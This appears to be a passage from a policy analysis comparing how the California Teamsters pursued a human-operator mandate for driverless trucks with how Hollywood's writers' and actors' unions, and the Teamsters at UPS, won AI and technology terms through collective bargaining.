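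On March 4, 2026, Xavier Becerra, a former state attorney general and US health secretary, posted, "Trucks still need drivers," and added that driverless trucks "must take a backseat to jobs and safety." Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* noted that he said this only after pressure from organized labor. The post supports the union's position in general terms but doesn't commit Becerra to signing a mandate or repealing the DMV's rules.

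The union had more leverage over Becerra before the June primary than after it. Polls still had him in single digits in April, according to NPR's *Republican Steve Hilton to face Democrat Xavier Becerra for California governor*, and a struggling candidate in a crowded primary needs allies. After he finished first, his only opponent was Hilton, whom President Trump had endorsed, so California's unions could hardly threaten to help Hilton win.

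Becerra won in November with nearly 60% of the vote on election night, Bradley and Fortin-Caldera (2026) reported in *Xavier Becerra elected as California's next governor, AP projects*. CBS News (2026) described the general election as a race about living costs, housing, energy and relations with the federal government. Driverless trucks were not a central issue.

Becerra enters office having "made few policy commitments during his campaign", according to LAist's *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026). LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that in September he declined to commit to guidelines Newsom had just laid out. As of early December, he does not appear to have said what he will do about the truck rules.

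Becerra could sign a new version of AB 2286 or have the DMV rewrite its rules, but either would take time. The DMV took a year to go from its formal notice to the current rules, and a bill he signed in the fall of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Aurora and Kodiak could use that time to build up their California mileage, and each new truck, depot and customer would make a reversal more expensive.

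Becerra might find it easier to settle the union's lawsuit. The state could agree to prepare the missing economic study and withhold driverless permits until it was finished. That would give the Teamsters a delay without requiring him to endorse a permanent mandate.

### Why did O'Brien approach Republicans?

The international union deals with whoever holds power in Washington, and O'Brien has worked to build ties with Republicans. In July 2024 he became the first Teamsters president to speak at a Republican National Convention. He praised Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Trump's toughness, and attacked large employers such as Amazon.

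That September, the union declined to endorse a presidential candidate for the first time since 1996. It had released an electronic poll of members in which 59.6% favored endorsing Trump and 34% favored Kamala Harris. The members who chose to respond may not represent the whole union, but O'Brien would have had trouble presenting an endorsement of Harris as what members wanted.

Teamsters regional councils in California took a different course, endorsing Harris soon after the international union announced its decision. Their choice suits the state's politics, because no Republican has won a statewide election there in 20 years. A California union gets more from choosing among Democrats in a primary than from courting Republicans, who rarely have the votes to pass or block a bill.

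Washington still matters to the California campaign because federal law can override state law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, which might have blocked a human operator mandate. O'Brien and Hawley opposed the idea, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The Teamsters can claim only part of the credit, since governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected.

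Hawley has gone further than most Democrats on driverless vehicles. In a September 2025 speech, he said that only humans should drive cars and trucks. Two months later, he and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. He also sponsored a Teamsters-backed bill to speed up negotiations over a new union's first contract.

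Trump gave O'Brien a say in at least one appointment when he chose Lori Chavez-DeRemer, a Republican O'Brien had recommended, as labor secretary. The Senate confirmed her in March 2025.

But the administration has helped the companies that want to remove drivers. In April 2025, the Department of Transportation announced a plan to reduce regulatory barriers to autonomous vehicles. Its trucking agency later granted the exemption that lets driverless trucks use warning beacons, after officials under President Biden had refused a similar request in December 2024. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, five months after the Senate refused to block such laws.

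Republicans in Congress are divided as well. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025 to create national rules for trucks with nobody aboard. Such a law could undo a Teamsters victory in California, so the union would have reason to seek Republican allies even if Becerra gave it everything it wanted.

### Is the outreach working?

O'Brien's supporters argue that Democrats take unions for granted when they know labor will endorse them anyway. Newsom's vetoes are good evidence for this. Labor had long supported him strongly, and he still rejected the Teamsters' main demand twice.

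Critics inside the labor movement think O'Brien has given Republicans credibility with workers and received little in return. John Palmer, a Teamsters vice president, called O'Brien's decision to speak at the Republican convention unconscionable. Trump's record since then has strengthened the critics' case. In January 2025 he fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving it with too few members to decide cases, and in March he moved to end collective bargaining at many federal agencies.

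On driverless trucks, the critics have the better argument so far. Hawley has given speeches and introduced bills, while the administration has made the trucks easier to operate. But loyalty to Democrats didn't produce a mandate either, and the senators who opposed the ban on state AI laws protected California's ability to pass a mandate.

The unions got their best results in 2026, when they could withhold an endorsement that Newsom wanted for a future campaign. O'Brien had less leverage over Trump because most members who answered the union's poll already supported Trump, who hadn't needed to promise them anything about trucks.

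## Why did Hollywood's unions win AI terms by bargaining?

The Teamsters needed a governor's signature. Hollywood's writers and actors needed the agreement of their own employers, who couldn't make much without them.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors and other performers. Both negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the big studios and streaming services together. A deal with the AMPTP binds companies that compete with each other, so none can gain an advantage by refusing the union's terms.

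### What ended the 2023 strikes?

The WGA first proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite writers' material. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. The writers then struck for 148 days. They could return to work on September 27, 2023, under a tentative three-year contract. DLA Piper (2023) described the contract as covering wages, streaming payments and health contributions as well as AI.

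The actors went on strike on July 14 and stayed out for 118 days, until their negotiators approved a deal in November. According to SAG-AFTRA (2023), 78% of the members who voted ratified it. The union valued the contract at just over $1 billion in new pay and benefits, so its members were voting on more than AI.

### What did the writers and actors get?

WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* states that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". This works more like a definition than a ban. A studio may generate a script, but the script doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material. If the studio then hires someone to revise it, that person counts as the first writer. The studio can't pay only a rewrite fee, as WGA West's *Know Your Rights* explains, or use the AI script to reduce the writer's credit.

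The company must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. It can't require them to use AI software, but they may choose to if the company agrees.

SAG-AFTRA's contract deals separately with two kinds of computer-made performer. One is the digital replica, which copies a real performer's voice or likeness. The producer must give at least 48 hours' notice before making one, get the performer's informed consent to make and use it, and in most cases pay for the use. Performers also receive residuals, the payments for showing a work again, if doing the work in person would have earned them. Producers can't use replicas to avoid hiring background actors.

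A synthetic performer is not a recognizable copy of any real person, so the producer needs nobody's consent to use one. The 2023 contract required the producer to notify the union and let it bargain over payment. If the producer broke this rule, the union could take the claim to arbitration but could seek only money, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023).

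The right to refuse a replica is weaker than it sounds. SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer could decline to hire anyone who refused. A star can probably negotiate, but a background actor who needs the day's pay may have to accept the scan.

### What changed in 2026?

Both unions renewed their contracts without another long strike. SAG-AFTRA and the studios reached a deal on May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), almost two months before the old contract expired. About 91% of voting members approved it, but turnout was only 19%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

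The new terms on replicas mostly close gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several:

- The consent and payment rules now cover replicas that a producer makes from existing footage, without scanning anyone.
- Producers will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica, for productions that begin filming from July 2027.
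- A performer who supplies their own replica must receive at least the daily minimum rate.
- Producers can't use a performer's replica during a strike if the performer could have refused to do the work.

The last of these protects the union's ability to bargain, because a strike has less force if the studio can keep filming with copies of the strikers. But it may be hard to enforce during a strike, when it matters most. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA could not arbitrate claims that arose after its old contract ended, and strikes usually begin after a contract ends.

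SAG-AFTRA had less success with synthetic performers. It had been expected to ask producers to pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called the idea a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

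Instead, producers agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must show that it adds value over both a human actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica matters because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, but the producer has to pay the real person it copies. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can now award more than the wages a human would have earned.

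But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects a dispute to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. That may be true of a television series on a tight schedule, but a studio planning a large film years ahead could start the process early.

Neither union won guaranteed pay for AI training. Before the talks, WGA negotiator John August said there had to be "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work", according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. The contract requires a company to notify the guild when it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and lets the guild request a discussion that includes pay, according to WGA West's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. SAG-AFTRA got a similar clause, which covers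 paid licenses to unaffiliated companies for AI systems sold to the public. A studio that trained a private model on its own films would apparently not have to give notice.

The directors' union also won notice of training licenses and an employer-funded program to help its members adapt to AI, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*.

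The writers and the actors accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three, so their next scheduled chance to renegotiate is in 2030. The studios proposed the longer term to SAG-AFTRA hoping for more stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The writers agreed to it in return for money for their health fund, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Four years is a long time to go without renegotiating AI terms, given how much the technology changed during the previous contract.

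### Have the clauses worked?

August said in March 2026 that the writers' 2023 protections had "held up" and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI. His account is encouraging because he was about to negotiate for stronger terms and had some reason to emphasize violations. But it doesn't show what would happen if a studio did try to replace writers.

There appear to be no public reports of an arbitrator ruling on the AI clauses in either union's main studio contract. If studios have barely used synthetic performers, the rules on them have hardly been tested. The replica rules probably get more use, but when a performer agrees to a scan in order to get a job, there is no dispute for an arbitrator to settle.

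### Which rules protect jobs?

Hollywood's AI clauses mostly set conditions and prices for using the technology, while the Teamsters' mandate is a staffing requirement. The WGA's 2023 agreement also set a minimum number of writers for a television series, but that requirement isn't in the AI part of the contract.

| Rule | What the employer must do | Can it use AI to employ fewer people? |
|---|---|---|
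| Human operator mandate | Keep a trained person in every covered vehicle | No, unless it runs fewer vehicles |
| WGA staffing minimum | Hire at least three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes | Not below the minimum, unless one writer writes every episode |
| WGA AI clauses | Disclose AI material and treat the human as the first writer | Yes |
| Digital replica clauses | Get consent and usually pay the performer | Yes, but not to avoid hiring background actors |
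| Synthetic performer clauses | Notify the union, bargain and show added value | Yes, if it can justify the choice |

The mandate and the staffing minimum directly protect the number of jobs. Neither guarantees the work will exist, since a studio can order fewer series and a shipper can send freight by rail. The other clauses mainly protect workers' income and control over their work. An actor whose replica appears in a scene gets paid, but the makeup artist who would have prepared the actor may not.

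A price can still protect jobs if it is high enough. When a replica costs as much as the performer, the studio saves little on wages by using it. The "Tilly Tax" would have extended this kind of charge to synthetic performers, which helps explain why SAG-AFTRA wanted it and the studios didn't.

A consent requirement is harder to apply to trucking. A studio that wants a famous actor's face needs that actor, and it built its film library from union members' work. A driverless truck doesn't imitate any particular driver, so a driver has no likeness to withhold or license. The Teamsters could ask for a fee on each driverless mile, but they would need a company to bargain with.

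### Why could Hollywood's unions make the studios bargain?

Official figures seem to contradict the usual explanation, which is Hollywood's high contract coverage (the share of an industry's workers whose terms a union contract sets). Unions represented only 10.2% of employees in motion pictures and sound recording in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union affiliation of employed wage and salary workers by occupation and industry*. In transportation and warehousing, 13.6% of workers belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 5.9% across the private sector (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

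Both categories are too broad to settle the question. The film category includes movie theater ticket sellers, and a survey about people's main jobs can miss an actor waiting tables between roles. The transportation category includes airlines, railroads and UPS, where unions are strong, so coverage among long-haul truckers is probably well below 13.6%. Coverage also seems to be falling. Transportation and warehousing lost 100,000 union-covered workers in 2025, according to Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers*.

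A better measure of a union's bargaining power is whether the employer can keep operating when members stop work. SAG-AFTRA's main studio contracts cover films, scripted prime-time drama and streaming, and are worth $3.47 billion a year. A studio can't easily replace a lead actor halfway through a series, and every major competitor has the same problem at the same time.

If drivers strike at one trucking company, its customers can hire another. Aurora and Kodiak don't need to hire Teamsters, so a strike by union drivers wouldn't stop their trucks and might bring them business. Better automation would weaken such a strike further, since driverless trucks can keep running during it.

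### What did the Teamsters win from UPS?

If this explanation is right, the Teamsters should be able to win technology terms from a company that depends on their members. They did so at UPS in July 2023, while AB 316 was still before the legislature. The two sides agreed on the contract, which covers about 340,000 workers, as a strike deadline approached (Hadero, 2023, *UPS reaches deal with 340,000-person union, averting potentially disastrous strike*).

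The Teamsters (2023) told members in a summary that the contract prevents UPS from introducing driverless vehicles without bargaining. O'Brien had complained that the old language was "very loose" and let the company act without sitting down with the union, according to FreightWaves' *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies*.

The contract is less protective than the summary suggests. The Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) excludes driverless vehicles from the changes UPS may make before the contract expires in July 2028. But if UPS wants them anyway, the agreement requires it to give six months' notice and bargain over the effects. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to the grievance procedure.

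Bargaining over effects usually covers matters such as retraining, transfers and severance, and doesn't give the union a veto. The union could argue that the first half of the clause is a ban, but the second half gives UPS a good counterargument.

Other clauses make automation less attractive. If new technology creates work that replaces or changes union members' jobs, those members have a right to that work and any training it requires. The Teamsters could use this right to claim remote-support jobs for their drivers. UPS also can't subcontract its tractor-trailer runs between facilities while a qualified driver is laid off, which would make it harder to give those routes to a driverless trucking company. UPS can't discipline workers based solely on technology either, a rule much like the one the Teamsters later won in state law through SB 947.

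These terms bind only UPS. If rivals without a union contract cut costs by removing drivers, UPS would face pressure to do the same, and the Teamsters would have to defend their terms in 2028.

The UPS contract also suggests that leverage alone doesn't determine what kind of rule a union gets. The Teamsters had 340,000 workers and a credible strike threat, but they settled for notice and bargaining, much as SAG-AFTRA did on synthetic performers, and did not get a permanent promise of a human in every truck.

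### Why did Newsom sign Hollywood's AI bills?

Hollywood's unions also seek legislation, especially to cover people and companies outside their contracts. The WGA can't strike against an AI developer that trains a model on its members' scripts, so it has supported disclosure bills and filed court briefs in copyright cases. SAG-AFTRA told its members in 2023 that they still needed laws on AI despite their new contract.

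In September 2024, the month he vetoed AB 2286, Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA supported. AB 2602 made contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable when the replica would replace work the performer would otherwise do in person, the contract doesn't reasonably describe how the company will use it, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. AB 1836 required consent from a dead performer's estate for many uses of a digital replica, with exceptions for purposes such as news and parody.

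Unions backed all three bills, so labor support alone can't explain why Newsom treated them differently. Cost is a more convincing reason. A company can comply with AB 2602 by writing a clearer contract, while the truck mandate would have eliminated most of the savings from automation.

The studios also had less reason to oppose AB 2602 and AB 1836. They had already accepted consent rules for replicas of living and dead performers in the 2023 SAG-AFTRA contract, and AB 2602 mainly helped people who had no union to negotiate for them. AB 1836 extended a right that California already recognized, since heirs had some control over a dead celebrity's likeness. Newsom could see that the industry already operated under similar rules. He had no such example for trucks, because no major carrier had agreed to keep a human operator permanently.

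These reasons are hard to separate, since the studios probably accepted the consent rules partly because the rules were cheap. But a contract can also change who opposes a law. If UPS had already promised to keep a driver in every truck, a state mandate would have added little to its costs while forcing its nonunion competitors to pay for drivers too. UPS might then have lobbied for the mandate.
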